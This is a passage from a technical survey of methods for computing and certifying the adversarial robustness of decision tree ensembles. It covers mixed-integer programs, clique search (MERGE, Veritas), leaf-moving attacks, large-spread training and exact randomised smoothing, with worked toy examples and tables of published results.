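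Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to one box of the input space. The nearest misclassified input must lie in a box whose leaf stores a wrong class, so it is enough to measure the distance from the input to each of those boxes and keep the smallest. The comparisons on the path from the root to a leaf limit feature j to an interval from lⱼ to rⱼ, where either end may be infinite. Along that feature, the gap between the input and the box is

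gⱼ = max(0, lⱼ − xⱼ, xⱼ − rⱼ),

which is zero if xⱼ already lies in the interval. An attacker can close each gap independently of the others, so the distance to the box is the norm of the list of gaps. For L0, it is the number of features that lie outside their intervals.

A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, and each leaf limits at most 6 features, so the calculation involves at most 384 gaps. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) credit *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) with a polynomial-time algorithm for single trees. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

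The same approach works for an ensemble with few cells. The toy ensemble has six cells and misclassifies the two where x2 is at most 3 and x1 is either at most 4 or above 6. Each of these cells is 1 away from (5, 5) along x1 and 2 away along x2, so the minimum adversarial distance is 2 in L∞, 3 in L1, √5 (about 2.24) in L2 and 2 features in L0. The point (4, 3) is at exactly this distance in all four norms.

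Larger ensembles have too many cells for this approach. VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, does list every set of inputs that share an output, but it struggles with data that have many features, such as images, according to Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*.

### Why ensembles are hard

The simple verifier for majority votes treats each tree separately, and the same method works for ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. For a given L∞ budget, the verifier finds the lowest value each tree can output in the box around the input, then adds these values. If the sum is positive, the ensemble must predict + everywhere in the box. For the toy ensemble at (5, 5), this gives the following results.

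| Budget | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum of the lowest values | Lowest score of any real input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exactly 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Between 1 and 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exactly 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

The largest budget the sum certifies is 1, although the true distance is 2. Tree 1 reaches its worst value when x1 is at most 4, and tree 2 when x1 is above 6. No value of x1 meets both conditions, so no input can produce the sum of −1.5.

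An exact method must work out which leaves can occur together, which is hard in general. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that merely deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is quick, but no known algorithm finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

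Their proof turns a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf worth −n, where n is the number of clauses, and every other leaf is worth +1. If all the clauses hold, the score is n. If any clause fails, the score is at most −n + (n − 1) = −1. Some input therefore gets a positive score exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

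The trees in this proof have a depth of only 3, so limiting trees to that depth does not make the problem easy when there are many of them. Stricter limits do help, and an exact polynomial-time method exists for L∞ when each boosted tree has a single split. The proof also concerns worst-case ensembles, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles produced by ordinary learning algorithms may be easier.

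### An exact answer from a general-purpose solver

Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, every condition is a linear equation or inequality, and the aim is to minimise a linear expression. They solved it with Gurobi, one of the commercial solvers for such problems.

The program has one unknown p for each different threshold, equal to 1 if the altered input is on the lower side and 0 otherwise. In the toy ensemble, p₁ stands for "x1 is at most 4", p₂ for "x1 is at most 6" and p₃ for "x2 is at most 3". The program also has one unknown for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. Three groups of constraints relate the unknowns to each other.

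- Thresholds on the same feature must agree. An x1 of at most 4 is also at most 6, so p₁ ≤ p₂.
- Leaves must agree with thresholds. In each tree the leaf unknowns add up to 1. At each node, those below the "true" branch add up to at most p, and those below the "false" branch to at most 1 − p.
- The altered input must be misclassified, so the values of the leaves it reaches must add up to 0 or less.

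The toy trees have one split each, so their leaf unknowns are simply p and 1 − p. The third constraint then becomes

1.5 − 3p₁ + 3p₂ − 2.5p₃ ≤ 0.

At (5, 5) only p₂ is 1, and the left side is correctly 4.5. Without the first constraint, the solver could set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which would make the left side −1.5. No input can produce that combination, and the same combination makes the sum of separate worst cases inaccurate.

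The remaining part is the distance to be minimised. The expression 1 + p₁ − p₂ gives the distance for x1, which is 0 if x1 stays between its two thresholds and 1 if it moves to either side.

| Norm | Expression to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (1 + p₁ − p₂) + p₃ | 2 |
| L1 | (1 + p₁ − p₂) + 2p₃ | 3 |
| L2 | (1 + p₁ − p₂) + 4p₃, the squared distance | 5, so the distance is √5 |
| L∞ | b, where 1 + p₁ − p₂ ≤ b and 2p₃ ≤ b | 2 |

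This works for any number of thresholds. A feature with K thresholds has K + 1 intervals, each of which adds a fixed minimum amount to the distance, and a weighted sum of the K unknowns plus a constant reproduces those amounts. It also works for L2 because the squares are calculated in advance, as part of the weights.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each p take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a minimum no larger than the true one. For the toy ensemble in L∞, this relaxed minimum is 1.2, with p₃ = 0.6. The solver then tries p₃ = 0, which makes misclassification impossible, and p₃ = 1, which gives a distance of 2, so the true minimum is 2. A large model may need a huge number of branches. If the solver stops early, the distance to the closest misclassified input found so far is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the smallest relaxed minimum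 among the open branches is a lower bound.

Even a search that runs to completion finds the distance only to within a small tolerance. When an input has to move strictly past a threshold, Kantchelian and colleagues place it 0.0001 beyond. That is negligible for most models, but Zhang and colleagues found an average L∞ distance of only 0.0008 for a web spam classifier whose features run from 0 to 1.

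The program grows in proportion to the model, but the solving time can grow far faster. Kantchelian and colleagues obtained exact distances in all four norms for 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, both for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. They then trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The solver had not finished on that model after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the distance to the best example it had found after an hour, which is only an upper bound.

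### Cliques of overlapping leaves

A method designed for trees can exploit the shape of the boxes. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* represents the ensemble as a graph with one vertex for each leaf. An edge joins two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap, which means that some input reaches both. The boxes of two leaves in the same tree never overlap, so the graph is multipartite, with one group of vertices per tree and no edges inside a group.

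A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. If every two boxes in a set overlap and their sides are parallel to the axes, then all the boxes share a common region, which is not always true of other shapes such as discs. This is because intervals on a single feature that overlap in pairs always share some stretch. A clique with one leaf from every tree therefore describes a region that inputs can fall in, and the sum of its leaf values is the score there.

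To check an L∞ budget ε, the algorithm discards every leaf whose box is farther than ε from the input, then finds the clique with the lowest sum. If that sum is positive, the ensemble is robust at this input. The number of cliques is at most of order n^K for K trees of n leaves each, and at most of order (2m)^d for m leaves in total and d features. The problem is therefore manageable with few trees or few features, but both bounds are too large to help with hundreds of trees and the 784 pixels of a digit image.

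For larger models, the algorithm merges trees in small groups. It lists the cliques inside each group, treats each clique as a leaf of one larger tree, and adds up the lowest values of the merged trees. In the toy ensemble, trees 1 and 2 have four pairs of leaves, but "x1 at most 4" and "x1 above 6" don't overlap. The other three pairs have values of 1, 4 and 1. For any budget below 2, the merged tree's lowest value is at least 1, and tree 3 adds 0.5, so the sum stays positive. One merge raises the certified budget from 1 to anything below 2, which is the best possible result.

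A binary search finds the distance by repeating this check with different budgets, raising the budget if the check succeeds and lowering it if the check fails. If the algorithm merges all the trees each time, the result is exact up to the precision of the search. If it stops earlier, the result is a lower bound, because a failed check may only mean that the sum was too pessimistic.

Devos and colleagues, who call the algorithm MERGE, report that it is orders of magnitude faster than the mixed-integer program and gives a better bound than the relaxed version of that program. They also report that, although merging in pairs takes at most six rounds for 50 trees, the work grows exponentially from round to round, and the algorithm often runs out of time or memory after the first few. Much of the merging does not improve the bound. Unless the last merge finishes, MERGE produces no adversarial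 example, so it gives no upper bound on the distance.

### A guided search with bounds on both sides

Veritas, the algorithm of Devos and colleagues, searches the same graph in much smaller steps. It builds up a clique one leaf at a time, taking a leaf from the first tree, then an overlapping leaf from the second, and so on. For an input of class +, the aim is to find the lowest score within the budget. Veritas rates each unfinished clique by

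f = g + h,

where g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. The term h adds, for each remaining tree, the lowest leaf value that is still compatible with the choices made. The real remainder can never be lower than h, so no completion of the clique can score below f. Veritas always extends the clique with the lowest f. This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and it guarantees that the first complete clique it selects has the lowest score of all.

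With a budget of 1.5 around (5, 5), the search starts from the earlier loose bound, f = −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. The first step chooses a leaf of tree 1. If x1 is at most 4, tree 2 can only output +2, and f = −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If x1 is above 4, tree 2 can output −1, and f = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Both values are positive, so a single step proves the ensemble is robust at this budget. With a budget of 2, the search ends in a complete clique with value −1 that contains the adversarial example (4, 3).

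If Veritas stops early, the lowest f among the unfinished cliques is still a valid lower bound on the score. To complete cliques sooner, Veritas first gives h less weight, which favours nearly finished cliques, and then gradually restores the full weight. Each complete clique contains real inputs, which are adversarial examples if its score is negative. Combined with the binary search, these results give lower and upper bounds on the distance, which meet when the searches finish.

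Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE on boosted trees for handwritten digits, using 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each, allowing up to ten seconds per step. Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of the searches, partly because pixel values are whole numbers, so the two bounds only have to enclose a single integer. MERGE found the same lower bound in 84.5% of the searches and a worse one in the rest. In 59% of the steps, Veritas reached MERGE's best bound more than 1,000 times as fast as MERGE did.

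They also tested the harder problem of finding an ensemble's highest output under random limits on the features. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees with depths of 3 to 8, and the time limit was 30 seconds. Veritas found exact solutions to three to five times as many of these problems as MERGE did, but many remained unsolved. Robustness checks are usually easier, because the small box around one input excludes most leaves from the start.

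With ten digits, the ensemble computes a separate score for each class. For an input of class y and a wrong class y′, Veritas looks for the largest possible value of T_y′ − T_y within the budget. A positive value means the prediction is no longer y, although a third class may score higher than y′. Repeating the search for every wrong class and keeping the smallest distance gives the distance to the nearest misclassified input. A later paper by Devos, Cascioli and Davis, *Robustness Verification of Multiclass Tree Ensembles* (2024), is about models with several classes.

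### Moving one leaf at a time

When a close upper bound on the distance is enough, an attack that uses the structure of the trees takes much less computation than an exact search. Zhang and colleagues start from any misclassified input and note which leaf it reaches in each tree. They then consider every valid combination of leaves that differs from the current one in a single tree. Among the combinations that are still misclassified, the attack moves to the one whose box is nearest to the original input, and it repeats this until no such move brings it closer.

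The attack can skip most trees at each step. The current example is the nearest point of its box, so it touches some of the box's sides. Only changing a tree that supplies one of those sides can shorten the distance. The attack can still end in a local minimum, where any improvement would require changing two or more trees at once. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues use 20 random starting points and add random changes after the search has settled. On the toy ensemble, the attack cannot improve its result because the two misclassified cells are equally far from (5, 5).

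The table compares the attack with the exact program and with HopSkipJump, the black-box attack that uses only predicted classes. It shows the average L∞ distance, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and the time per input on 20 processor threads. The models are boosted ensembles trained in the ordinary way, and the one for MNIST handwritten digits has 200 trees for each of its ten classes.

| Dataset | Exact distance | Time | Leaf attack | Time | HopSkipJump |
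|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.013 s | 0.235 | 0.001 s | 0.256 |
| Covertype | 0.028 | 10 min | 0.032 | 0.04 s | 0.074 |
| Higgs | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 0.012 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 28 s | 0.001 | 0.05 s | 0.023 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 6 min | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.117 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 15 min | 0.028 | 0.37 s | 0.065 |

On datasets where the exact program took minutes, Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, whereas most of the other averages cover 500. This makes the ratios on the datasets with 50 inputs approximate.

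HopSkipJump overstates the distance by 15% on the breast cancer data and by a factor of almost 30 on web spam. It can get stuck when there are many features because it follows the boundary between the classes in small steps. In a tree ensemble, that boundary has many corners where every small step leads away from the original input. Moving to a different leaf can get past such a corner.

The leaf attack is close to exact on most of the tabular data but finds distances about twice the true minimum on the two image datasets. Its results are better in L2, where the largest ratio of the distance found to the true minimum is 1.67 for ordinary boosted ensembles. On random forests in L2, it matches the exact average to two decimal places on six of nine datasets and exceeds it by at most 7% on the others. The attack's output does not indicate how close its result is to the true minimum.

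### Many inputs, one model

Measuring robustness over a whole test set requires thousands of these searches on the same model. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that the adversarial examples tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 examples with the exact program on MNIST and on web spam, and fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

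Their method first identifies these features by attacking 100 inputs, ranking the features by how often the adversarial examples change them, and keeping the top 5%. It then uses further batches of 100 inputs to test whether a search limited to those features would miss less than a quarter of the cases in which an adversarial example exists. If the test cannot confirm this with 90% confidence, the method enlarges the set to at most 40% of the features.

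For every later input, the method fixes all other features at their actual values and removes the branches that the input can then no longer reach. The remaining ensemble is smaller and faster to search. Any adversarial example for it also fools the full ensemble, because the example never reaches the removed branches. If the search finds nothing, an adversarial example that changes one of the fixed features may still exist. A version called "mixed" then searches the full ensemble, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the ordinary search would.

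The table shows the time for 10,000 inputs with XGBoost models of 50 trees of depth 6.

| Dataset | Exact program | Exact program, mixed | Veritas | Veritas, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 9.9 min | 4.7 min | 5.3 s | 3.8 s |
| MNIST | 23.9 min | 4.7 min | 47.9 s | 22.4 s |
| Higgs | 3.3 h | 1.8 h | 20.4 s | 8.6 s |
| Vehicle | 2.5 h | 44.2 min | 19.4 min | 10.0 min |

The mixed version was on average four times as fast as the full search across ten datasets, three types of ensemble and both search methods. Searching only the smaller ensemble was nine times as fast, but it missed an adversarial example for 7.5% of the inputs on average and for 17.1% in the worst experiment. Cascioli and colleagues found no consistent benefit for datasets with fewer than 25 features.

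The shortcut is safe for measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget, which requires only a yes or no for each input, and the mixed version gives the same answers as a full search. For the minimum adversarial distance, the mixed version gives only an upper bound, even when it uses the exact program, because it returns the nearest example in the smaller ensemble and a nearer one may require changing a fixed feature.

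The columns for the exact program and for Veritas also measure different tasks. The exact program looks for the nearest adversarial example, while Veritas, as used here, checks one fixed budget and returns the example that the model misclassifies most confidently. The same difference affects Cascioli and colleagues' conclusion that Veritas is 25 to 60 times as fast as the leaf attack across four datasets, because the leaf attack was minimising a distance. For 10,000 MNIST inputs, the leaf attack took 48 minutes and Veritas took 0.8 minutes.

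Model size affects running time more than any of these refinements. On the MNIST model with 50 trees and two classes, the exact program took about 0.14 seconds per input. On the model of Zhang and colleagues, with 2,000 trees and ten classes, it took about 2,600 times as long, even running on 20 threads. The program can also be slow on random forests. Cascioli and colleagues reduced their forests from 50 trees to 25 before running it, and on two of the ten datasets it still didn't get through 10,000 inputs in six hours.

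### The fewest features that change a decision

The mixed-integer program finds the exact L0 distance, which is the fewest features an attacker has to change. Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast greedy attack that finds an upper bound on this distance by repeatedly changing the feature that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class. At (5, 5), changing x1 can lower the score from 4.5 to 1.5, while changing x2 can lower it only to 2, so the attack changes x1 first. Changing x2 as well lowers the score to −1, which gives a distance of two features, the correct answer here.

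To find the best single change, the attack traverses each tree once and records which leaves the input could reach if at most one feature changed. This avoids a separate prediction for every threshold in the model. By Kantchelian and colleagues' own formulas, this reduces computation by at most a factor of about the number of trees, although they call the reduction exponential.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compute the exact distance differently. They first convert a random forest into a logical formula for each class, which is the hard step but is done only once per model. They then use that formula to analyse each decision. Each numerical feature is represented by the interval between thresholds that contains its value. For each tree, a formula specifies which inputs make the tree vote for a given class.

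A sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts any list of values in order, combines the trees' votes. Given formulas A and B, each comparator outputs "A or B" first and "A and B" second, which moves true values to the front. The network's k-th output is true exactly when at least k trees vote for the class. With two classes and n trees, output n/2 (rounded up if n is odd) is therefore the formula for the forest. With more classes, the method compares them in pairs. Class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that don't vote for j is at least n.

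A second stage converts the result into decision graphs, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. From these it is easy to extract the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula made up of facts about the input that are together sufficient and necessary for the prediction. The fewest features that must change then follow from three rules:

- a single fact counts as 1, since changing its feature removes it;
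- "A and B" counts as the smaller of the two numbers, since breaking either part is enough;
- "A or B" counts as their sum, since both parts have to fail.

The third rule holds because the two sides of an "or" in these formulas never share a feature. In Ji and Darwiche's example, a classifier labels a patient as susceptible to a disease because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. The count is the smaller of 1 and 1 + 1, so changing one feature, her age, is enough. The toy ensemble adds scores instead of counting votes, so Ji and Darwiche's conversion doesn't apply to it directly, but the rules do. The ensemble predicts + at (5, 5) because x1 lies between 4 and 6 or because x2 is above 3. Either fact is enough for that prediction, so both must change, and the count is 1 + 1 = 2, which is the L0 distance.

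This last calculation takes time proportional to the size of the complete reason. Another algorithm lists every smallest set of changes that flips the decision, whereas a single run of the mixed-integer program returns only one. The conversion requires the most computation. For a forest of 100 trees of depth 4, trained on a dataset with seven features and five classes, the first stage took 7 seconds, compared with 55 minutes for an existing method. But the rules depend on the second stage, which requires more computation, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how that computation grows with the size of the forest.

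## Can an ensemble be built so that its robustness is easy to measure?

Trees that test the same feature interact, so measuring an ensemble's robustness exactly requires a slow search for the worst combination of leaves. Some researchers therefore train models in which these interactions don't occur or are easy to account for.

### One split per tree

A tree with a single split depends on only one feature. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, group the trees of such an ensemble by the feature they test. The score then becomes a sum of separate step functions, one per feature:

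T(x) = F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + … + F_d(x_d).

Because an L∞ budget limits each feature separately, the lowest score within it for an input of class + is the sum of the lowest values that the features can reach on their own:

lowest score = Σⱼ min F_j(xⱼ + δⱼ), each minimum taken over |δⱼ| ≤ ε.

In the toy ensemble, trees 1 and 2 both test x1. Together they output 4 between their thresholds and 1 on either side, and tree 3 adds 0.5 at (5, 5). With a budget of 1, the attacker can reduce the x1 part from 4 to its minimum of 1. The lowest reachable score then stays at 1.5 until the budget reaches 2, when x2 can reach 3 and tree 3 outputs −2, which makes the score 1 − 2 = −1. This gives the exact L∞ distance of 2 without a solver or a search through combinations of leaves.

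For each feature, the algorithm sorts the thresholds within reach and keeps a running total as it passes them. With T trees, this takes time of order T log T per input. To find the minimum adversarial distance, it repeats the check at each budget that brings a new threshold within reach. There are at most T such budgets, so the total time is at most of order T² log T.

The shortcut depends on the norm. Under L1 or L2, changing x1 uses up part of the budget for x2, so the features can no longer be analyzed separately. Robustness under L0 is still easy to measure, because the attacker picks the features whose changes lower the score most.

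Restricting each tree to one split reduced accuracy little, if at all, in Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments. On eight two-class datasets, ordinary boosted trees of depth 4 were at most 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ordinary one-split ensembles, and on one dataset they were less accurate. The table shows five of the datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, training minimised the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary loss.

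| Dataset | ε | Depth 4, accuracy | One split, accuracy | One split, robust accuracy | Robustly trained, accuracy | Robustly trained, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% | 97.1% | 1.5% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% | 75.3% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 96.6% | 95.3% | 57.2% | 88.8% | 77.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 97.0% | 90.8% |
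| Speed signs 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 85.8% | 88.7% | 46.3% | 87.1% | 72.4% |

A model whose robustness is easy to measure isn't necessarily robust. The ordinary one-split ensemble for digits has a robust accuracy of 0.1%, which the exact method can find with little computation.

With deeper trees, the sum no longer separates by feature, because a leaf two splits down can depend on two features. Andriushchenko and Hein then use a simple bound that adds up each tree's own worst value. For ordinary trees on the digits, this bound proved none of the test images robust, while the exact mixed-integer program found that 10.4% were. But when they trained the trees to minimise the worst-case loss implied by the bound, it came within 0.5 percentage points of the exact robust accuracy on all eight datasets. These deeper trees were also more robust than the robustly trained one-split ensembles on seven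 of the eight.

The position of the thresholds probably explains much of this. Most pixels in the digit images are either 0 or 1, and the robustly trained model put almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of up to 0.3 rarely moves a pixel across a threshold. Because such a change can affect few splits, there are few interactions between trees that the bound could fail to account for.

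### Trees that keep their thresholds apart

Another way to prevent interactions is to keep the thresholds of different trees far apart. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, call an ensemble "large-spread" if any two thresholds v and v′ that different trees place on the same feature satisfy

|v − v′| > 2ε.

Within the budget, a feature can move anywhere in an interval of width 2ε. That interval is too narrow to contain thresholds from two different trees, so each feature can affect at most one tree at any given input. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

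The toy ensemble has thresholds at 4 and 6 on x1, so it meets the condition only for budgets below 1. If tree 2's threshold were at 8 instead, the condition would hold for every budget below 2. With a budget of 1.5 at (5, 5), x1 could then cross 4 but not 8. The lowest outputs of the three trees would be −1, 2 and 0.5. Their sum, 1.5, is the real score at (4, 5), unlike the sum of −1.5 from the original ensemble.

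The 2023 method is for ensembles that decide by majority vote. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change to the input that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. These changes involve different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. To fool an ensemble of 101 trees, the attacker needs 51 wrong votes, and the smallest change that produces them combines the 51 smallest individual changes. The size of this combined change is the largest of the 51 sizes in L∞, their sum in L0 or L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares in L2. The ensemble is robust if that size exceeds the maximum allowed for an attack. With N nodes and m trees, the check takes O(N + m log m) time in any of these norms.

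Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in their random forests broke the rule, because the trees reused the same thresholds on a few important features. Their training algorithm starts with a larger forest than it needs and moves trees from it into the ensemble one at a time, choosing the tree with the fewest conflicting features. It pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discards the tree if conflicts remain after a set number of rounds. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each group.

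They compared the results with ordinary random forests that also had 101 trees of depth 6. These are the figures for the largest L∞ budget on each dataset.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary, accuracy | Large-spread, accuracy | Ordinary, robust accuracy | Large-spread, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
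| Malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The ranges come from inputs that SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests, could not settle within a second. SILVA settled some of these when given more time, but on the digits it still had no answer for 166 images after ten minutes each. The verifier for large-spread ensembles settled the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory.

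### Extending the idea to boosting

In a boosted ensemble, wrong leaves can lower the score by different amounts, so the attacker has to weigh the effect of each change against its size. This is still simple under L∞, because changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues add up each tree's worst reachable leaf in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). The sum is exact for a large-spread ensemble and takes time proportional to the number of nodes to compute.

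Under L1 and L2, the changes do compete for a shared budget, so the problem resembles packing a knapsack. Each leaf the attacker could reach has a weight (the size of the change needed) and a value (how far it lowers the score), and the attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree. The algorithm fills in a table of the largest possible reduction in the score for each budget, adding one tree at a time.

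The toy ensemble can illustrate this if we replace trees 1 and 2 with a single tree that has two splits. No two trees then share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget. At (5, 5), the attacker can move x1 by 1 to lower the score by 3, and move x2 by 2 to lower it by 2.5.

| Largest reduction in the score | L1 budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined tree only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
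| Combined tree and tree 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |

The score is 4.5, so a budget of 3 is enough to change the prediction and a budget of 2 is not. For L2, the weights are squared distances.

The table needs whole-number weights, but real distances have decimals, so the algorithm multiplies them by a power of ten. For L1, each extra digit makes the table ten times as wide. To save time, the algorithm can round the distances down and the budget up. The verifier then misses no attack but may report attacks that don't exist.

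Calzavara and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method exists for L1 or L2 unless P = NP, even when no two trees share a feature. In their proof, each tree has one split. Crossing a tree's threshold uses about s units of the attacker's budget and raises the score by s, where s is a different whole number for each tree. An attacker who has a budget of G and needs to raise the score by G must choose trees whose values of s add up to exactly G, which is a standard hard problem.

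The paper makes the same claim for L0, but its own method contradicts it. An attacker gains nothing from changing more features than the ensemble tests, so the table never needs more columns than that, and filling it in takes polynomial time. The L0 proof has a gap because it turns a number s into a tree with s splits, and s can be exponentially larger than its number of digits.

The training procedure modifies LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use any threshold within 2ε of it on the same feature. For L0, the attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no two trees may share a feature. The table shows the results for the largest budget in each norm, and gives ranges where the verifier for the ordinary model reached its limit of ten seconds per input.

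| Norm | Dataset | ε | Ordinary, accuracy | Large-spread, accuracy | Ordinary, robust accuracy | Large-spread, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.88 |
| L∞ | Digits 2 and 6 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.97 |
| L∞ | Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.96 |
| L0 | T-shirts and dresses | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
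| L0 | Digits 2 and 6 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.65 | 0.96 |
| L0 | Web spam | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |
| L1 | T-shirts and dresses | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| L1 | Digits 2 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.84 |
| L1 | Web spam | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.89 |

Boosting removed most of the accuracy loss seen with majority voting, at least on these datasets. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this is because each new tree learns to correct the earlier ones. The evidence that large-spread ensembles are more robust is weaker. At these budgets, only the two results for digits under L∞ and L0 lie clearly above the range for the ordinary model. On clothing under L1, the large-spread model is less robust.

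### Averaging over noise exactly

Randomised smoothing is a method from the literature on neural networks that gives certificates, which are proofs that no adversarial example lies within a certain distance. It has nothing to do with the sigmoid splits used to attack trees. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original model predicts most often. If that class has probability p > ½ under the noise, the new classifier's prediction cannot change within a radius R. Two kinds of noise give certificates for two norms:

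- L1: with uniform noise between −λ and λ on each feature, R = 2λ(p − ½).
- L2: with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The L1 formula follows from how much the noisy inputs overlap before and after the input moves. They fill a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving the input by an L1 distance r moves the box too, leaving at most a fraction r/(2λ) of it outside its old position. The probability p can therefore fall by at most r/(2λ), and it stays above ½ as long as r is less than R.

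For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies of each input. The certificate then holds only with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 copies correctly, the sample shows only that p is at least 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate p exactly for ensembles of one-split trees. They group the trees by feature, as Andriushchenko and Hein do, and calculate the probability that the noise puts each feature in each interval between thresholds. The noise is independent across features, so they can combine the features one at a time into a distribution of the total score. They first round the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 steps, to limit the number of possible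 totals.

With uniform noise of λ = 2.5 around (5, 5), the x1 part of the toy ensemble is 1 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The x2 part is −2 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives the distribution of the score.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 4.5 | 0.36 |

The score is positive with probability 0.94, so the smoothed classifier is certain to predict + anywhere within an L1 distance of 5 × 0.44 = 2.2.

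In the L2 results for the boosted version of the method, the calculation took about 1.2 seconds in total for around 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6, with more than 500 trees, and the average certified radius on the digits 1 and 5 was 33.1% larger than with 100,000 samples.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary model, accuracy | Smoothed model, accuracy | Smoothed model, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
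| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 74.7% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.4 | 95.0% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.8 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.8 | 96.0% | 96.3% | 89.6% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the formula for R uses nothing about the model except p. Horváth and colleagues note that an earlier method by Wang and colleagues certified only 23.0% on the digits 2 and 6 at this radius. But that method used an incomplete verifier on an unsmoothed model, so the gap reflects differences in both the models and the tightness of the proofs.

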